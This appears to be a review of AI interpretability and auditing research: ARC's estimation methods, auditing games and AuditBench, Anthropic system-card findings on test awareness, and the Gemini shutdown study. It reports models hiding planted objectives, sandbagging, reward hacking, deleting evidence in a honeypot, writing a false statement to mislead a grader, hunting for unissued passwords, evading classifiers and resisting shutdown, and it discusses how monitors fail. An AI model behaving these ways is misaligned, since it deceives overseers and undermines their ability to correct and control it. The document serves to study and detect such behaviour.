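Covariance propagation treats the activations in each layer as a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. It calculates each layer's means and covariances from those of the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method is approximate because the outputs of ReLU are not normally distributed. In this example, half of them are exactly zero. Cumulant propagation reduces the error by also tracking relations among three or more quantities.

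### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how good a heuristic argument is by how much surprise it removes. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output has a probability of 1/2, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR of two random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), about 106 bits.

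| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these patterns make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore has the form "X or not X", which is always true, so the patterns fully explain its output.

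Surprise accounting measures rival explanations on a single scale, which the interchange tests in the previous section could not do. It also counts a lookup table as an explanation when no other explanation has a lower total. Its weak point is counting the bits, which is easy for a circuit with a few pairs of gates, but ARC has not yet created a formal language for writing heuristic arguments about networks in general.

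### Detecting behaviour that happens for a new reason

An auditor could also use an explanation to monitor a model. In mechanistic anomaly detection, she explains why a behaviour occurs during training, then looks for cases where the same behaviour occurs for a different reason. The usual example is an AI that guards a diamond watched by a camera. In training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI later feeds the camera a false picture, the screen looks the same, but the explanation from training no longer accounts for what it shows.

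False alarms are a serious problem for this idea. If the AI protects the diamond with a new kind of lock, the picture on the screen also has a new cause, but a harmless one. The monitor would have to distinguish harmless new causes from harmful ones, and ARC has not published a method for this that works on a realistic model.

### Estimating rare failures

The more direct use of an explanation is to calculate how often a model fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a program that inspects a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Suppose we know from the structure of the model and the program that the conditions are independent, and that each holds once in a million inputs. The probability of an alarm is then

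10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one such case, and by the 3/n rule, even three million tests without a failure can only bound the rate at one in a million. Using the model's structure, testers can measure each condition separately, so about three million inputs are enough for a rough estimate.

The estimate is only as reliable as the structural claim that the three conditions are independent. If they share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Data from three million inputs would probably look much the same in either case, except perhaps for a few inputs on which all three conditions held.

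Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for this problem, which they call low probability estimation, on transformers with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code, they chose 256 tokens that a model ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

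Importance sampling looks for inputs that cause the rare output and corrects for having looked. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability under the search, then

P(rare output) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x causes the output, otherwise 0]

Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. A tester draws 1,000 prompts from a distribution in which half contain the word, and sees about 500 failures. The tester weights each failure by 10⁻⁶/0.5, the word's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test distribution. The estimated failure rate is then 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or one in a million.

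The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works from the model's final activations and doesn't need to find a failing input. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare token. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other. For example, if one part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other is its square, the two are uncorrelated, but recombining them produces the pair (0, 1), which never occurs. If that pair produced the rare token, QLD would overestimate the token's probability.

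Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, then a simpler method that barely beat guessing the same number for every token. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can search for an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash's output as random. If a model misbehaved only when it received a secret password, the failing input would be similarly hard to find.

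The ranking also depended on how the researchers scored the methods. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which their measure of error is undefined. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. When Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the models and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, with a measure that can handle zeros, importance sampling no longer ranked first.

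They also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies around within a distribution fitted to the model's normal activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat it because QLD's errors tended to be overestimates.

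For safety, a false zero is the worst of these errors, because an assessor who accepted it would expect no failures. An overestimate would probably lead her to investigate unnecessarily. Even the best of these methods has only estimated which single token a tiny model would choose on randomly generated text. The failures that worry people, such as writing subtly sabotaged code, involve long outputs and realistic inputs.

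### The matching sampling principle

ARC now judges its methods by whether they can do at least as well as random sampling, and it calls the belief that this is possible the matching sampling principle. To state it, let M be an architecture and θ its weights, so that M_θ(c, x) is the network's output for a context c and a random input x. In a safety application, M_θ would include a catastrophe detector and output 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Let π be an explanation of the network, ε a tolerance and G an estimator that may depend on the architecture.

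The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every ε above zero, G must then satisfy three conditions:

1. **Time.** G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. **Accuracy.** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
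3. **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. Without the context c, π could simply contain the network's average output and G could return it. The context prevents this because an explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for every possible context.

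"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC uses it to mean that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose G runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time, while its explanation suggests an average of zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would keep its estimate of zero for the other inputs and answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structure implies that they also give 1. A rough test is whether the method avoids random sampling, but ARC acknowledges that this test is not entirely correct.

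Much of the principle's meaning depends on the undefined word "mechanistic", since ordinary sampling already satisfies the first two conditions on average. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. An outsider would find the principle harder to refute, because someone could dispute whether a given method qualifies.

Matching sampling would also not be enough to detect very rare failures. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹². The standard deviation of the output is then about 10⁻⁶, and with ε = 0.001, equivalent to a million samples, the principle permits a typical error of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times larger than the probability itself. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. This expectation motivates the whole programme but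 is not part of the principle.

### Results on random and trained networks

ARC began with problems in which there was nothing to explain, such as estimating what fraction of a high-dimensional sphere lies on the chosen side of several random cuts through its centre. ARC's researchers found a mechanistic method for this problem that competes with sampling in theory and in practice. They then turned to MLPs with random weights. In 2025 they reported that cumulant propagation competed with sampling in experiments on these networks, and they gave a sketch of a proof.

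*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this result with an explicit algorithm, experiments and an error analysis. Earlier work had mostly stopped at covariances, and the paper extends the method to relations among any number of activations. Parulekar and Liu note that the method can beat sampling even for some low-probability events. This is a success for estimation without sampling, but a random network has learned nothing, so the explanation π can be empty. The experiments therefore don't test whether anyone can find an explanation of learned structure.

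Training makes the problem harder. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on them, because the method ignores relations among many activations, and training could make these as important as relations among a few. In 2025, ARC's researchers reported substantial progress with a different method, but not a solution.

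ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers such a network fully understood only if researchers can estimate its accuracy from its weights. *AlgZoo* argues that the field is not close to understanding all of these models in that sense, and that networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy to understand before researchers can hope to explain ones with billions.

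Later in 2026, ARC said it had still not explained the AlgZoo models and that doing so would be a huge milestone. A commenter on its announcement that year claims to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of the models, including one with 432 parameters. His code is private, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he presents the programme as a backup in case other alignment methods fail, and says its success depends mainly on two bets.

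One working assumption is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, if more balls than expected end up on one side of a simulated billiard table, people can eventually find out why and predict the imbalance from the dynamics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks it very likely holds for neural networks too, which he regards as more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

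The riskier bet is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training. Training searches by gradient descent, and ARC hopes that a similar search, run alongside it, could find the explanation with a similar amount of computation. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

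The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second, although some cases fit the first poorly. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. ARC's researchers could find no simple heuristic argument for it. If the first bet is right, either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the explanation.

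AlgZoo is more relevant to the second bet. Its networks are tiny, yet skilled people have failed to explain many of them. That suggests that explanations are not easy to find by hand, but the bet is about an automated search that nobody has built yet.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 has published detailed objections and gives the ambitious version of the programme roughly a 0% chance of success. One objection concerns facts that a model has picked up from its data. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the reason lies in American history rather than in the network. Anyone explaining the model has to take some facts like this as given. But if they can take any regularity as given, they could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what an auditor needs them to explain.

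ARC replied in 2026 that it would look for the simplest set of facts about the data that imply a network's behaviour. That "Obama" often follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas a statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. ARC also now accepts fewer facts without explanation. It once thought it might have to take the value of a queen in chess as given, but it now expects to derive how losing a queen changes a chess program's chance of winning. The reply is plausible, but ARC has not yet tested the approach on a network trained on real-world data.

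The former researcher's other main objection is that a search for good explanations could waste effort on things the model never learned. A model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. The search could use up all its effort deriving the theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. In 2025, ARC had no method for directing the search to what matters.

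ARC now says it no longer needs one. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. The estimator would use computing time to handle unstructured details. A single explanation removes the need to choose what to explain, but it makes the second bet more demanding, because the search has to find an explanation for everything the model has learned.

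### Trust in explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. For a model with a trillion parameters, its explanation π might also have about a trillion, and only the estimator would use it. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC illustrates this with a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. The estimated chance of winning would be lower in the games the program intended to lose, even though the explanation would never contain the sentence "the program is not trying".

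An auditor would therefore not have intrinsic trust in the model, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because she would not know how it reaches its decisions. She would be trusting an estimator, partly because of its record. She could check its estimates against sampling for failures common enough to observe, then rely on it for rarer failures, where its estimates had not been checked. Even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs would be expected to produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

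A proof about the estimator could support that extension, but the guarantee ARC is seeking would hold on average, over random contexts and random training runs, so it would not certify a particular model. ARC also doesn't require G to verify that π is true. In its main plan, an algorithm that monitors the training process produces the explanation, and the estimator accepts it. The auditor would need reason to believe that this algorithm had worked on the model she was auditing, which might be unlike the models researchers had tested it on.

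She would also depend on the definition of failure. The estimator predicts how often a detector would flag an output as catastrophic, and someone has to build that detector and specify the inputs. Another commenter on the announcement objects that no one can tell from the weights what people wanted or which outcomes they would accept. ARC partly avoids this problem by asking how likely it is that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. It concedes that the estimate would miss a takeover hidden so well that the investigation found nothing.

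## Tests of whether interpretability finds hidden problems

ARC's estimators are not ready for models of realistic size, but auditors already use probes, sparse autoencoders and translated activations on such models. The most direct way to test these tools is to hide a problem in a model and ask someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. Audits of real models before release provide further evidence, although nobody knows in advance what problems the model has. Both kinds of test need to compare the tools with simpler methods, because a tool adds little if it finds only what asking the model a few questions would have revealed.

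### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to score well. They then trained it to conceal this objective from people who tried to elicit it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found the objective.

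The game showed that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But a score of three out of four doesn't measure what interpretability contributed, and the study introduced methods that don't need access to the model's activations. In user persona sampling, for example, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. When writing as the user, the model may reveal what it has learned to hide as the assistant.

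In a later game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used models that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box access, which lets auditors send prompts and read replies, was not enough to identify these models. This doesn't show that reading the activations would have been enough.

Games with human teams are also hard to learn from, because each needs several skilled auditors, and a team that has been told the answer cannot repeat the same game with a different tool.

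### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

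The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had displayed it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models only to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and also penalised others for confessing. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, this made 56 models.

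The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if a separate model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0% |
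| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. The helper model made these methods much more effective by writing many varied prompts and returning all the replies at once.

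Five of the tools were white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had not been penalised for confessing. On these models, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, or to about 51% if steering towards honesty is excluded. Text completion with a helper model reached 86.6% on the same models.

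White-box tools made almost no difference to auditing success on models that were trained on conversations and not penalised for confessing. Among models penalised for confessing, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The penalised models trained on conversations were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

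This is a poor result for interpretability, but the comparison was not entirely even. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper model wrote new prompts and could take hints from the investigator. An autoencoder cannot show a feature for Russian foreign policy if none of the prompts activates it. Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, since it has them produce the kind of text they were trained on. The results are better evidence about these versions of the tools than about what activations contain.

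### From a tool's output to an auditor's answer

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest three explanations.

Investigators may not use a tool enough. When text completion was available without a helper model, the investigator didn't try it in two thirds of its audits. A tool can also distract investigators. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads.

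The third explanation matters most for interpretability. Checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features closely related to this behaviour, which represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

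The autoencoder did help in another case, in which a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 audits by chatting and in eight with the autoencoder, using its features for regulation and criticism of government to choose what to ask about. The number was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling or text completion with a helper model.

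White-box tools did not help with auditing a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Persona sampling with a helper model revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the method used to plant it. When the audited model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

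A stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. The experiment still shows why researchers should test a tool with someone using it, because the autoencoder would have looked successful on the programming model if they had scored only whether the right feature appeared somewhere in the output.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Developers publish system cards with new models to explain how they tested them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, company emails show that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's misconduct, and that the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

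Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave on any of the 100 prompts. But in more than 80% of its responses, it said that the situation looked like a test, so the result didn't show how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this awareness. They chose ten autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and four differences between contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a fictional scenario and a real one. They then suppressed each direction by steering and ran the tests again.

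| Test | Unsteered responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned responses, unsteered | Misaligned responses with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The often-quoted rise in misalignment from 0% to about 8% is correct, but it is the highest result on one test. Most of the directions gave rates between 1% and 5% or no misaligned actions at all, so quoting only the highest exaggerates the effect. The effect is probably still real. Ten random features, suppressed just as strongly, produced no misaligned actions. And even if the unsteered rate had been 3%, the highest that the rule of three allows after 100 responses with no misalignment, eight or nine misaligned responses would be unlikely.

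It is less clear why the steered model misbehaved. Without steering, recognising a test might have kept the model from misbehaving, either because it was trying to pass or, as Anthropic suggests, because the test reminded it of its principles. The steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one response, it did its routine tasks and deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves unsteered. A steering direction could also combine awareness of tests with something related to ethics, although the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct.

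Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted misbehaviour without steering. When an earlier version of the model didn't mention a test, four of the features separated its aligned responses from its misaligned ones slightly better than chance. This suggests they have some influence in ordinary use, but not much.

Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved for other reasons.

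Reading Sonnet 4.5's responses, a simpler method than steering, had already shown that the model suspected a test. Steering added an estimate of what it might have done if it hadn't. For Claude Haiku 4.5, reading the responses was enough for Anthropic to withhold the full results of a similar set of tests. In the passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it didn't trust those results to represent behaviour in real situations. The alternative to steering is to write tests that a model doesn't recognise, and Anthropic considers its steering results a strong reason to do so.

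Another check compares two models' outputs without interpreting any activations. The researchers took the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 gave to each possible next token and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in the response. It sometimes mentioned them on prompts where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't, which is some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being tested without saying so.

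Anthropic repeated the steering on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua points out that the model mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misalignment hardly changed. He tentatively attributes this to a change in training. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts that resembled the honeypots, so Opus 4.5 may have relied less on recognising a test as a cue to behave well. The steering may also have failed to remove awareness that the model didn't express. Hua would be more confident if the mentions had fallen to zero. A commenter objects that steering could also eliminate the mentions by making the model less willing to say what it suspects.

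### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has since made this kind of analysis a regular part of its audits. In February 2026, it used activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

For the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic translated activations into words at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits and looked for signs that the model suspected a test. It found awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, only seven showed unspoken awareness. So the method doesn't detect awareness everywhere, though ordinary coding also contains fewer cues that could lead to false positives. A probe for the same awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translations.

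Suppressing awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased its cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

In one incident the researchers examined, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway, and added an unused variable to its script stating that it had not. The translated activations described the variable as a trick to mislead an automated grader, which the model never mentioned in its text. A reader of the script could have caught the false statement without interpretability. The translation added a possible motive, but Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader had caused the behaviour.

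Some steering results would have been hard to guess. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords it hadn't been given. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse, apparently because the feature also represents the code as bad. An auditor who assumed that a feature with an alarming label causes the behaviour it describes would have predicted the opposite. Steering towards a peaceful or relaxed state made earlier versions deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

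A simple text search explained the source of some of the bad behaviour better than examining the model's internals did. Anthropic found it difficult to trace changes during training to particular internal representations, but in some cases it found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases or commands from the behaviour.

Anthropic's June cards contain similar findings. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but this had only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model knew some of its actions broke rules, and significant awareness of being tested, which the model didn't always express.

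The main verdicts rest mostly on evidence other than interpretability. In the summary of its July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic bases its assessment of the model's alignment on simulated audits and on monitoring of internal use. The monitoring found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. The card analyses the model's internals in a later part on how reliable the assessment is, so interpretability serves mainly as a check on whether the behavioural evidence can be trusted.

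In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It did so because of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, so those incidents affected the estimate more than anything the company had found in the models' activations.

Some readers think even the behavioural verdicts are too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that most of the evaluator models belong to the same family as the model under test. If they share its assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

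### The Gemini shutdown investigation

Reading a model's reasoning and changing the prompt are sometimes enough to find the cause of its behaviour. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could indicate a drive for self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro without analysing activations.

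The model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time and submitting all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

| Version | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
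| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team first read the model's reasoning. In the second version, whenever the model didn't comply, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish its task or save its progress. This suggested that it was unclear which instruction took priority, so the team clarified this in the prompts. With the clarified prompts, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs.

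The researchers didn't have to assume that the written reasoning was faithful, because they used it to form a hypothesis and then tested that hypothesis by changing the instructions. By the rule of three, 1,000 compliant runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Google DeepMind also doesn't claim that its wording would work in other settings.

In Palisade's own published study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, some models resisted shutdown even when told clearly to allow it. The study covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under a stricter prompt, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade thinks ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. The DeepMind team also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its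 own.

One commenter also disputes what full compliance shows, because a model might work out that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal and comply only because an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help a model achieve its goal. A member of the DeepMind team replied that instruction-following and a goal of finishing this particular task are enough to explain the results, so the case is no longer evidence of a general drive to survive, although it doesn't rule one out.

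Test awareness complicates this case too. When instructed to allow shutdown, Gemini raised the possibility in 89% of non-compliant runs that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Its behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

### Planted and natural problems

We can score an audit of a planted problem because we know the answer, but the planting may make the problem easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A problem that develops gradually over long, varied training might leave no such trace. In their own tests, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the problem was planted. Averaged over tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a naturally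 misaligned model would resemble.

Test results also depend on whether the model describes its problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 clinical models with a planted bias concerning race, gender or age. The more readily a model described its bias, the more often an investigator with only black-box tools found it (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 is perfect). A high success rate may therefore mean only that the models readily described their planted problems.

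The investigator in AuditBench also knew there was a hidden behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. The benchmark cannot measure how often the same investigator would report a problem in a harmless model, which would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to delay a release.

A tool's failure to find a planted problem can be more informative than its success. If it misses a narrow behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, they have little reason to rely on it to find more diffuse problems. But natural problems are not always harder to find, because a model may have no incentive to hide them. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient to find important failures that behavioural methods miss.

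Researchers could get closer to an answer by reusing naturally occurring problems whose causes they have since confirmed. The early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian are a good candidate. Auditors who had never heard of the case could try to trace the behaviour of one of those versions to the faulty training data, some using white-box tools and some working without them.

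## The dispute over practical results, complete understanding and theory

Some researchers take the mixed results of the auditing tests as a reason to use whatever already works on current models. Others think the results show the need for a much deeper understanding of networks, or for new theory. Few people on any side want the other work to stop. The sides mostly disagree about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

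### The case for practical results

Neel Nanda was one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of it is probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda and his team explained their change of strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their argument has five steps:

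1. The main aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, to go well. Research should pay off within about ten years.
2. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress unless an objective task gives them feedback.
3. Some tasks on today's models resemble the problems of future models closely enough that success on them is real progress.
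4. Partial understanding is enough for these tasks, while complete reverse-engineering still looks far off.
5. The next interpretability researcher should therefore usually work on such a task.

The team calls these proxy tasks, and calls the larger goal behind each one its North Star. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them. The proxy task is then to suppress awareness of the test in a current model that acts this way. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and build more complicated ones only if these fail.

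The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time, ideally two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that would confirm what they have found, and extend the limit at most once. One project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks and reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this by having the base model write the text and using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

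The team's experience supports the premise about feedback. In 2024 it reduced the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders but could not say what a lower error was good for. It learned more by comparing autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on a practical task.

The premise that proxy tasks track future problems is weaker, and the team itself warns that researchers can over-optimise a proxy. For example, if a benchmark contains 100 lies and the model first writes "I should lie now" in its reasoning for 95 of them, a detector that looks for this sentence scores 95%. The same detector would miss every lie by a model that never writes the sentence. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to replace the proxy when it does.

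A good proxy may soon stop being useful. Google DeepMind considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available proxies for learning how to suppress test awareness in later models. Yet the same kind of steering hardly affected misalignment in Claude Opus 4.5, and it is unclear why. A commenter on the post expects a similar problem with prefilling, because it may work only on models that don't check for it. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model about prefilling before auditing it.

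The Sonnet 4.5 audit and the Gemini shutdown investigation both support the premise that partial understanding is enough, but in both cases the researchers already had a behaviour to explain. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when researchers pursue both understanding and a measurable result, they end up neglecting understanding. Nanda's team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when auditors had to find a model's hidden objective. The team admits this task was imperfect, because the auditors had a dataset with some obviously suspicious documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

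### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His argument can also be put in five steps:

1. A model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims until it can act on them, may behave exactly like one that isn't.
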